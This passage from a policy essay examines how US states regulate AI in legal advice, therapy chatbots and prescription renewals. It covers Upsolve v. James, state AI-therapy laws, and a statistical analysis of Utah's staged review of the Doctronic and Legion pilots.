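Utah and Arizona have also opened legal services to new kinds of business. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has run a regulatory sandbox that lets approved companies depart from the usual rules while reporting data on their services to a regulator. Arizona's ban on non-lawyers owning law firms ended in 2021. Utah's regulator has reported few complaints about harm relative to the number of services. But as with nurses, complaints miss many errors, and reviewing a sample of the advice would be more informative.

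### Upsolve v. James

Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train people who aren't lawyers to help New Yorkers with the form for answering a debt collection suit. One volunteer would be John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx. Debt collectors file about a quarter of all suits in the state's courts, and in 70 to 90 percent of these the defendant never responds and so loses by default. The volunteers would promise to charge nothing, to follow rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and to advise only within a training guide reviewed by outside experts. Upsolve had in effect written a small scope of practice, but New York had not agreed to it.

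Upsolve argued that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and in 2022 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it against the programme. The Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025) set that order aside. The appeals judges agreed that the state was regulating speech, since the volunteers would do nothing but talk. But they held that the ban was "content neutral" because it applies whatever the advice is and whether it is for creditors or debtors. New York therefore had to meet only an intermediate standard, which requires that the law serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

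In March 2026 Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled for the state under that standard. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. Kaplan noted that Upsolve could post its whole training guide online, including when to raise each defence, but the state may restrict individual advice because people are most likely to rely on it. He also considered Upsolve's promise of accurate advice irrelevant because the law has to cover everyone who might set up such a service.

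That last argument is strong against a general right to advise but weaker against a narrow exception, because the state could approve this guide and this training without approving everyone's. Kaplan accepted that New York might have chosen a lighter requirement, but held that the choice belonged to the state.

Shapiro and Burrus's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, reports that the Supreme Court declined to review the 2025 decision and that the case is now back before the Second Circuit. It argues that the state should have to produce evidence of harm, which Kaplan did not require. The Cato Institute (2026) also supports Upsolve and cites *Chiles v. Salazar*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about talk therapy. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* notes that advocates for poor people took opposing positions, and several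 legal aid organizations backed the state.

A law can restrict who may give advice while staying neutral about content, but it can hardly stay neutral when it judges whether the advice was good. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* argues that the First Amendment is no defence to malpractice, so states could hold advisers liable for bad advice even if Upsolve wins. Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment covers what machines produce, so it is unsettled whether the same protection would extend to a chatbot.

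### Why a limit by subject fits chatbots badly

People already use chatbots for this work. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18 percent of court filings by people without lawyers, and a pending federal suit in Illinois concerns whether the company behind such a chatbot is practising law. A New York bill introduced in 2025, Senate Bill 7263, would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that would be unauthorized practice if a person gave it. The owner could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. This is nearly the opposite of the Texas software exemption, which requires only a notice.

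A developer who wants to comply with such a law could block the whole subject of debt, but then the chatbot couldn't explain a form that the state itself publishes for people without lawyers. Blocking only personal advice would allow such explanations, but a user could get around the block by describing her own case as a friend's, or by asking what "a person" should do when a creditor sues after seven years.

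The American test, which separates general information from advice tailored to a particular person, worked tolerably for books because an author doesn't know who the reader is. But a chatbot may have read the user's court papers earlier in the conversation. "Tick this box if the creditor sued too late" is general information in a pamphlet, but it may be tailored advice in that conversation. A filter that examines only the chatbot's answer can't distinguish the two. It would also need the earlier messages, and even those may not show whether the user is a defendant or a student.

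The English approach avoids this problem by reserving formal steps, which software can control much more reliably. A developer can require a solicitor's approval before the system files a claim, regardless of what was said in the conversation. But this doesn't protect a defendant whom a chatbot wrongly tells to ignore the lawsuit. She files nothing and loses by default without the system ever attempting a reserved act.

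## Limiting influence over a client in therapy

A therapist who treats a client for depression tries to change how the client thinks about herself and spends her days. The client may change her beliefs, make new friends and end her marriage, and the therapy may still have gone well. A rule that capped how much a therapist may change a client would therefore forbid the treatment.

States and professional bodies regulate therapy with two kinds of rules. Licensing rules determine who may offer therapy, and conduct rules limit how therapists use the influence their work gives them. Since 2025, several American states have passed laws on AI therapy. Most of these laws extend the licensing rules to software but add few conduct rules.

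### Who may offer therapy

Therapy is hard to reserve for licence holders because it looks so much like ordinary conversation. People discuss grief and failing marriages with friends, priests and hairdressers, and no state wants to license all of them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Because that definition is so broad, the Act exempts religious counselling if it is openly faith-based and nobody presents it as clinical care. It also exempts peer support, which is encouragement from people who have lived through mental illness or addiction, and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy.

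Title protection covers some of what the practice acts miss. Nevada already restricted the practice of psychology, counselling and related professions to people with a state credential. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) also bars people without one from using titles such as "therapist" or "counselor" to present themselves as qualified.

Coaches usually stay outside these laws by not claiming to treat anyone. Colorado has conceded in court that life coaches may lawfully give advice that the state forbade licensed counsellors to give. A client can therefore hear the same words from a licensed counsellor and from a coach who answers to no licensing board.

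### Restraints on influence within therapy

The American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code forbids psychologists from having sex with current clients or with anyone who was a client in the past two years. Even after two years, the psychologist has to show that the relationship does not exploit the former client. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code sets the period at five years. A client's agreement is no defence, since her dependence on the therapist may be the reason she agreed.

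The standard for other double roles is more flexible. A psychologist should not become a client's employer or business partner if the second role could reasonably be expected to impair the psychologist's judgment or harm the client. In a small town, a therapist whose client runs the only grocery shop may buy food there.

Psychologists must also explain early on what the therapy involves, what it costs and when they might have to break confidentiality. They may work only on problems they are trained to treat. For other problems, they must get training, consult someone or refer the client elsewhere. They must end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed. Under the counselling code, counsellors should also avoid imposing their own values.

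Undue influence is a separate idea that comes from the law of contracts and wills. If a client rewrites her will in favour of her therapist, her family can ask a court to cancel the gift by arguing that the therapist's wishes replaced hers. Nobody can observe this directly, so courts infer it from signs such as dependence, secrecy and haste. In many American states, if there was a relationship of trust and the circumstances are suspicious, the burden shifts to the therapist, who must produce evidence that the client chose freely.

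These rules remove motives that compete with the client's welfare, let her agree to the aims and methods, and stop the relationship from continuing for its own sake. They don't measure how much she changed. This seems the right approach for any agent whose job is to change someone's mind, because a large change may be exactly what the person wanted. It works less well when the competing motive is hard to see. A company that earns more when users talk to its chatbot for longer has a less obvious conflict of interest than a therapist who sells a client a car.

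Licensing boards can enforce conduct rules only against people they license. Excluding a practitioner from the profession can therefore leave clients less protected if they keep consulting him, and bans on AI therapy have the same problem.

### Chiles v. Salazar

A professional association can tell its members what not to say to clients, but a state that does so has to satisfy the First Amendment. In 2019, Colorado prohibited licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors, meaning any attempt to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. A counsellor who broke the law could face a fine, probation or the loss of her licence. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law as it applied to her conversations with clients.

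In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Chiles, a counsellor challenging Colorado's restriction on helping minors try to change their sexual orientation. Lower courts had upheld the law as a regulation of treatment that affected speech only incidentally. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that Chiles only talks with her clients, and that a state can't turn talk into conduct by calling it a treatment. The law also favoured one viewpoint, because it let a counsellor help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not try to change it. The lower courts must now apply strict scrutiny, which requires Colorado to prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The justices did not decide whether the law passes that test, though SCOTUSblog reported that they strongly hinted it would fail.

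Gorsuch pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952, so on Colorado's reasoning a state could have banned counsellors from affirming gay clients at that time. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, replied that Chiles was a licensed professional treating minors and that states have long regulated medical treatment. The 1952 example is hard to answer, but a state that can't act on professional consensus has little else to help it decide which therapies are harmful. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* objects that no earlier decision had applied strict scrutiny to a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy.

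Most conduct rules, such as a ban on sex with clients, should survive. Malpractice suits can continue because a client has to prove that a breach of duty injured her, and Gorsuch thought this requirement left enough room for free speech. Informed consent rules are less certain to survive. Gorsuch explained that they usually avoid strict scrutiny because they accompany a physical procedure, which talk therapy doesn't involve. A state would probably have to defend its consent rules for talk therapy as factual disclosures in commercial speech, which also receive lighter review.

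Licensing itself looks fairly safe, since Gorsuch distinguished laws that set qualifications from laws that dictate a professional's point of view. But he also argued that Colorado's law had no long tradition, noting that the first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976. A future challenger could use that date against counsellor licensing too. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will make other laws on professional speech harder to defend.

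Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately in *Chiles* that a law restricting therapists' speech by subject but not by viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". Bans on AI therapy are closer to that kind of law because they apply regardless of the opinions the software produces. A court might even treat them as content-neutral, as the Second Circuit treated New York's limits on legal advice in *Upsolve v. James*. A developer challenging a ban would also have to show that a chatbot's output is protected speech, which is unsettled. *Chiles* therefore threatens AI therapy bans less than it threatens laws about what human therapists may say, and a law that only requires a company to disclose that its product is an AI should be safer still.

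### Bans in Illinois, Nevada and Vermont

The Illinois Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. This rule explicitly covers online AI. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and preparing notes if they take full responsibility for what it produces. They need the client's written consent to record or transcribe a session for this purpose. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or write treatment plans without their review. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

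Parts of the Act probably go further than legislators intended. A therapist may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", and unlike the rule on treatment plans, this ban has no exception for output she reviews. This would seem to bar her from using software that flags a client's suicidal message overnight. The Act's list of licensed professionals also omits physicians, so read literally, the Act stops psychiatrists from offering therapy at all. Legislators presumably meant only to exempt them from the limits on AI.

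Nevada's law focuses on how a company programs and describes its product. Companies may not provide an AI system that is "specifically programmed" to deliver what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. They also may not state or imply that a system can provide such care, or call it a therapist or a doctor. Self-help products remain legal if they don't purport to offer professional care. Human therapists may use AI only for administrative tasks, and public schools may not use it to do the mental health work of a counsellor or psychologist. A company that breaks the rules on AI products can owe up to $15,000 per violation, and a therapist who misuses AI faces discipline by a licensing board.

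More states followed in 2026. Rhode Island copied Illinois's law almost word for word, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by the maker of a wellness app. Moen says the law took effect in June, but *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives its effective date as January 2027. Becker's also reports that offering AI therapy without a licensed professional has been an unfair trade practice in Maine since July.

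The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) bars companies from offering mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them. Professionals may use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law, but they must review and approve the services. A company that violates the Act also breaches the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both the attorney general and injured users can sue.

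Vermont counts even "nonlicensed" psychotherapists as professionals if they are on the state's roster. A person on the roster can therefore offer therapy without a licence, while software can't offer it independently, however well it performs. The law is thus partly a rule that therapists must be human, which is easier to apply than a test of competence but harder to justify on the basis of training.

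### Laws about what a company claims

Tennessee's 2026 law prohibits only advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. According to Moen, the penalty is $5,000 per violation, and users can sue. A company can comply by changing the product's description without changing the product.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Colorado, but the state's final law is much narrower than a ban. The bill as introduced would have prohibited anyone from offering psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it (Colorado General Assembly, *HB26-1195*, 2026). The enacted version dropped that prohibition (Colorado General Assembly, *House Bill 26-1195*, 2026). It bars companies from claiming that an AI system provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist, and from suggesting that therapist-client confidentiality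 protects users' data. It exempts wellness tools, such as journaling and coaching apps, that don't diagnose or treat disorders and that clearly state they don't replace clinical care. The law doesn't set its own penalty amount.

Colorado is stricter with therapists but, unlike Illinois, lets AI communicate therapeutically with a client if the therapist takes part in real time. Reading the transcript afterwards doesn't count. The rule is unusually precise about what supervision means. It also removes most of the software's economic benefit, because the therapist has to be present for every conversation.

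California's legislature passed its own AI therapy bill, SB 903, but Moen reports that the governor vetoed it. The state does have a law on companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing social conversation.

### Utah's disclosure and data duties

Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots but regulates how they treat users. *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (Utah Legislature, 2025) requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before the first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' messages or identifiable health information, and may share the health information only in limited cases, such as with a contractor who needs it to run the service. Advertisements must be clearly labeled, and the company may not use what people type to decide which products to advertise to them. Chatbots that only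 deliver scripted exercises or match users with a human therapist are exempt. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 for violating an order, and a court can make the company give up money it earned by breaking the law.

These duties resemble the conduct rules for therapists. The disclosure partly serves the purpose of informed consent, and the limits on advertising address a conflict of interest. But the duties still allow a company to use someone's messages to decide whether to show her an advertisement for the chatbot itself. The company could apparently offer her a paid upgrade when she sounds most desperate, which is close to what the law of undue influence is meant to prevent.

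The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the bill that created this chapter, also gives companies a defence if the state accuses them of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing law. To use it, a company must have filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development, how the company handles emergencies, and how it puts users' mental health ahead of "engagement metrics or profit". It must also describe tests to ensure that the chatbot's output is no riskier than therapy with a licensed human. That standard is demanding, but the company designs the tests and the bill doesn't require the state to approve the policy.

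The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the law as giving companies "a defined path" to offer these tools. Utah can therefore influence products that remain on the market, whereas Illinois has little control over how a chatbot treats users once its maker stops calling it therapy. The law's weakness is that emergency procedures appear only in the optional policy. A company that doesn't want the defence must disclose that its product is an AI and protect data, but the chapter doesn't require it to refer a suicidal user to anyone.

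| | What it prohibits | What stays allowed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy, including by AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Administrative help and notes for therapists; religious counselling, peer support, self-help materials | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | AI specifically programmed for mental health care; claims that AI can provide it | Administrative help for therapists; self-help products | $15,000 per violation |
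| Vermont | Companies offering mental health services that no professional provides | AI tools under a professional's review; approved research | No figure in the Act; private suits allowed |
| Colorado | Claims that AI provides psychotherapy; therapists using it with clients without taking part | Wellness tools with a disclaimer; training; approved research | No figure in the law |
| Tennessee | Claims that AI is a qualified mental health professional | AI products that make no such claim | $5,000 per violation |
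| Utah | Selling users' messages; using them to choose advertisements; failing to disclose AI | Mental health chatbots that follow these rules | $2,500 per violation |

### Evidence that a chatbot can help

The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-NV) campaigned for the state's ban. Its *AI regulation in Nevada* argues that companies were offering "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. The chapter's members also compete with these products. Supporters of Illinois's law were open about this interest. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that lists protecting human providers' jobs among the law's aims. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective treatment.

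A randomized trial gives that objection some support. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built specifically for therapy at Dartmouth College. The trial included 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder; 106 got four weeks of access and 104 went on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group, a large difference by the standards of such trials. A similar gap remained four weeks later.

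A waiting list is a weak comparison because people who know they are waiting may expect no improvement, but it is the relevant one for someone who can't afford a therapist or find one nearby. The trial can't show whether Therabot works as well as a human therapist. It also can't show whether Therabot is safe without supervision, because staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be at risk. The trial is better evidence for supervised chatbots than for unsupervised ones, and it provides little evidence about general chatbots not designed for therapy.

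A ban on AI therapy can block the research that might justify changing it. Vermont and Colorado exempt studies that an ethics board oversees. The AI therapy laws in Illinois and Nevada have no such exception, though researchers in Illinois could argue that an invitation to join a trial doesn't offer therapy "to the public". Nevada's wording is harder to get around because it covers any system that a company makes available to a person in the state.

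### A nightly conversation about depression

Suppose a woman with depression talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night for a month. It never calls itself a therapist. It asks about her day, reassures her, and suggests that she get up at a fixed time and plan one enjoyable activity for each morning. Planning activities like this is a standard technique for treating depression.

In Illinois, the state could argue that these replies are a service provided to improve her mental health. The company could answer that it offers a general product and that its replies are only interactive self-help. The Act's definition of "therapeutic communication" includes reassurance and empathy, but the Act uses that term only to limit what therapists may let AI do. The company probably has the better argument. If it lost, the penalty would depend on how violations are counted, since the Act doesn't define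 a violation. The maximum would be $10,000 if offering the product counted as one violation, but $300,000 if each of 30 conversations counted separately.

Nevada's law almost certainly doesn't apply to this chatbot, because nobody specifically programmed it to provide mental health care. The test also creates a bad incentive. If the company noticed that many users were depressed and hired psychologists to improve the replies, the chatbot would look more like a product the law prohibits.

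Vermont defines mental health services as those provided through both therapeutic communications and "therapeutic decisions", meaning final clinical decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Reassurance alone would seem to fall outside that definition, but telling a user that she has major depression and should stop seeing her counsellor might fall within it. In Tennessee and Colorado, a company avoids a violation as long as nobody claims that its chatbot is a therapist. Colorado's rule also covers what the chatbot itself says, so a single reply offering to be a user's therapist could violate it.

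Of these states, Utah is the most likely to cover the conversations. Its definition applies if the conversations resemble confidential talks with a therapist and a reasonable person would believe that the chatbot can "help a user manage or treat mental health conditions". After a month of nightly advice, many reasonable people would believe that. But the disclosure rule would do little for her, because the chatbot has to repeat the notice only after seven days without use. Someone who talks to it every night would see the notice once, at the start, unless she asked.

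Laws on companion chatbots may fit her case better because they don't depend on whether the conversation is therapy. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve states regulate systems that hold ongoing conversations, and that crisis procedures are common in these laws. Most of the laws have not taken effect yet, and their definitions vary. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write such rules to exempt some of their key products.

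A crisis procedure would help this woman if she mentioned suicide, but not if she just stayed depressed and kept talking to the chatbot. A psychologist treating her would eventually have to consider whether the sessions were helping, and end them or refer her elsewhere if they weren't. None of the AI therapy laws in these six states requires the maker of a general chatbot to find out whether she is getting better.

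## Admitting an AI system to a scope and widening it in stages

A nurse gains a scope of practice by passing examinations, completing supervised hours and obtaining a licence, but software has no comparable route. *AI in Clinical Medicine*, State of Utah slides about a work group that advises the medical board, lists the lack of any framework for competency, scope or oversight among the gaps in current regulation.

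Utah has tried admitting AI systems by contract instead. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement that suspends a named rule for one company's product, for a limited time and on stated conditions. The agency that regulates the field must also sign. Zachary Boyd, the office's director, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that regulators risk getting stuck because regulation moves slowly, and that Utah wanted to let companies proceed while the state managed the risks.

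The first of these agreements to cover prescribing was with Doctronic, which runs a chatbot that discusses people's symptoms and offers $39 video visits with its physicians. The parties signed it in October 2025, and according to Deseret News (2026) the programme started that December.

### The rule Utah suspended

Authorizing prescription renewals without a licence is unlawful in Utah. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the state's Division of Professional Licensing agrees not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's system for 12 months, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The Division also agrees not to discipline the professionals whose names appear on the renewals, provided they only lend their names and don't deal with the patient directly.

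This is much less than a licence. Patients can still sue, and every law that the agreement doesn't mention still applies. Utah also can't waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA's choice not to intervene, which Utah doesn't control.

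The Center for Data Innovation defends the approach, arguing that it settles responsibility in advance. Without the agreement, a pharmacist who filled an AI-authorized renewal might violate scope-of-practice rules, because most pharmacy laws assume that a physician approved it. The argument is sound in principle, but the agreement is loosely drafted. It protects Doctronic's own professionals by name but doesn't mention discipline for the pharmacist who fills the renewal. It does let the system authorize renewals "to a pharmacist", which presumably makes filling them lawful. The signed text is still headed "Draft", and it twice cites title 59 of the Utah Code where it must mean title 58. These mistakes are small, but they matter because the agreement is meant to identify exactly which rules the state has suspended.

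### One permitted act and a list of drugs

Doctronic's system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or alter a treatment plan. If the Utah patient from earlier takes 10 milligrams of amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, the system may renew that dose, but only a clinician can reduce it to 5. The system has a wider scope for renewals than a pharmacist limited to one emergency refill, because it may renew more than once before the patient has to see a clinician. The agreement leaves the number of renewals for each drug to the "accepted standard of care".

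The formulary has 192 entries, compared with the four groups of drugs that Utah's pharmacists could prescribe at the time. It includes contraceptives, blood thinners, and drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic chose to leave out injectable drugs.

The protection a closed list offers depends on the people who check it. Doctronic promised in its proposal that the drugs would have "low abuse potential", but the signed list included butalbital, a barbiturate found in some headache pills. It also included flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms and can itself cause dangerous ones. The state later removed both drugs.

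To renew a drug, the patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software compares the photograph with data from Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it works, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the software's clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy labeled as AI-generated.

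The system must escalate the case to a physician if the records show a newer dose or schedule, if other information conflicts, if the patient may be having a complication from the drug, or if the case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" of complexity. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send any renewal back to a physician.

An auditor can easily test the trigger for a changed dose by feeding the system a mismatched record and checking how it responds. The auditor can't test the complexity trigger this way because the agreement doesn't specify the thresholds.

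### Three phases of review

Utah's second agreement on renewals, with Legion Health, covers only psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published a summary of the agreement's terms. Both agreements begin with a physician approving every renewal and end with spot checks.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted act | Renewals of 192 listed drugs or combinations | Renewals of non-controlled psychiatric drugs, but not antipsychotics |
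| Physician approves before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| After that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly samples |
| Agreement required to advance | No figure | Above 98%, then above 99% |

Legion's escalation triggers are also more specific. Its system must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. An auditor could write test cases for each trigger.

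Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often its physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it advances, and that agreements are published so that the public can see the standard. Without a number in Doctronic's agreement, the state can use its judgment, but an outsider can't tell whether the company has earned its next phase.

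One of Doctronic's measures is the share of eligible requests that the system approves without modification. The office insists that a company should gain nothing by escalating less, but treating approvals as a mark of performance works against that.

Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement is void and the Division can enforce the ordinary rules again. A change in the law can also end the agreement if the parties can't agree on an amendment. Doctors who face losing their licences can usually demand a hearing, but a company in the pilot can't. Easy removal is probably the arrangement's best feature, because a state can reasonably admit a newcomer on thinner evidence if it can remove it quickly.

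### What 250 cases can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. If the system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of 250 correct renewals in a row is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So a perfect record over 250 cases still allows, at the usual 95% level of confidence, a true error rate of up to about 1.2%. In a programme that renews 10,000 prescriptions a year, that rate would produce about 120 errors a year.

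Legion's system doesn't need a perfect record. More than 98% agreement over 250 cases allows four disagreements, and more than 99% over 1,000 allows nine. The chance of passing depends on how often physicians would disagree with the system in the long run:

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the 250-case test | Chance of passing the 1,000-case test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
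| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

A system with 3% disagreement, well above what the state intends to allow, would pass the first test about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the second, but physicians do that review after the prescriptions have gone out, so about 30 disputed renewals would have reached patients by the end. The first test protects patients better but gives the state less information about the system.

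These figures assume that cases are independent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare for *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the system misses that a patient's kidneys are failing, it may get all three renewals wrong. Doctronic's agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients, which avoids much of this problem, but the office later described it as 250 prescriptions, which could come from far fewer people.

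Rare but serious mistakes are the hardest to find. If one renewal in 1,000 would put a patient in hospital, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 renewals would include no such case, and a 29% chance that all 1,250 would include none. Spot checks are even weaker. Suppose the system then renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, two of them dangerous, and physicians review 5%. Reviewers would take ten months on average to come across the first dangerous one, and an agreement lasts twelve months. Reports from patients and pharmacists are likely to reveal such a problem sooner.

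The state has since improved the test for Doctronic. Each group of medications must now reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. If these groups match the nine classes in the formulary, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Blood thinners and related drugs make up only five of the formulary's 192 entries. Under the old rule, they could have moved to the second phase based largely on prescriptions for allergy pills and vitamins.

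However, testing each group separately makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If the state applied Legion's 98% mark to nine groups, each with a true agreement rate of 97%, there would be about a 71% chance that at least one would pass. The office would need to look at all the groups together before promoting any of them.

### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's early results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. A second physician then reviewed those requests. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

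For every 1,000 requests, the system recommended 720 renewals and escalated 280 cases. The first physician questioned about 65 of the renewals, and the second still had doubts about roughly 22. Physicians thought about 87 of the escalations were unnecessary.

Utah told the medical board in a slide deck, *Healthcare AI*, that physicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That is a fair comparison, but when a physician objected to the system, a second physician upheld the objection about a third of the time. If the first physicians had objected at random, the second would have upheld only about 9% of their objections, so the first physicians were probably noticing something about those cases.

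The 97% figure is also biased upward, because the second review covered only the objections and so could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second review of the renewals that the first physician approved might have found mistakes too. Even 97% would fail Legion's first test, and 91% would fail it badly. Whether a system passes may therefore depend less on the system than on whether the state counts the first opinion or the more favourable of two.

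The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. If the results came from 250 requests, which would mean 180 recommended renewals, the true agreement rate on first review could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. The state has arranged an independent review.

Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician had to approve every renewal. These results therefore provide no direct evidence about how patients fare without that check.

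### Agreement with doctors and safety

Suppose a hospital stops a man's blood-pressure drug because it is damaging his kidneys, but nobody cancels the old prescription. He misunderstands the discharge instructions and asks Doctronic for a renewal. The software finds an active prescription and he reports no problems, so it recommends another 90 days. The reviewing physician reads the same answers and record and agrees, and the renewal counts as a success in the pilot.

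This could easily happen, because the system and its reviewers may lack the same information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a Surescripts record shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but doesn't reliably include blood tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses or discharge notes. If neither the system nor the reviewer has seen the discharge note, their agreement is weak evidence that the renewal was safe.

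Agreement rates can also mislead because a physician who sees the software's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it, as may have happened with the lawyers who check Garfield's documents. A disagreement over a vitamin also lowers the rate as much as one over a blood thinner. Doctronic has tried to address this by rating the risk in each disagreement, and none of the cases it had reported after about three months exceeded "minor-to-moderate" risk. Those ratings can't cover dangers that both the system and the physician missed.

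A company can also raise its agreement rate by escalating every difficult case. That is safe for patients, but the results then apply only as long as the system stays that cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The system would then renew prescriptions in harder cases, which the earlier results would not cover.

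A reasonable reply to much of this is that physicians' ordinary renewals are not especially careful either. The memorandum points out that covering clinicians often work through a queue of requests with little review of each one, and that Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. It cites estimates that failing to take medication is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. A system no more accurate than a busy clinic could still save lives if it led more people to keep taking their drugs.

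But the memorandum concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine her. The pilot also covers long-term illness, where past records matter most. The memorandum's reassurance about the formulary is weaker still. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, and the memorandum itself says kidney tests are relevant to that drug.

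The state could get better evidence by having outside physicians judge a sample of renewals with the full medical record, without knowing whether software or a clinic had approved them. It could also compare hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients with admissions among similar patients who renewed in the usual way. The Utah Department of Commerce said in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the pilot would track safety outcomes, adherence and cost, among other things. About three months after launch, however, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

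The same update reported no serious safety incidents. That is encouraging, but incident reports, like complaints about nurses, can miss many errors. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

### The medical board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the Doctronic programme immediately. The board objected that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It also argued that each refill requires a practitioner to reassess the patient, and that people who renew without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

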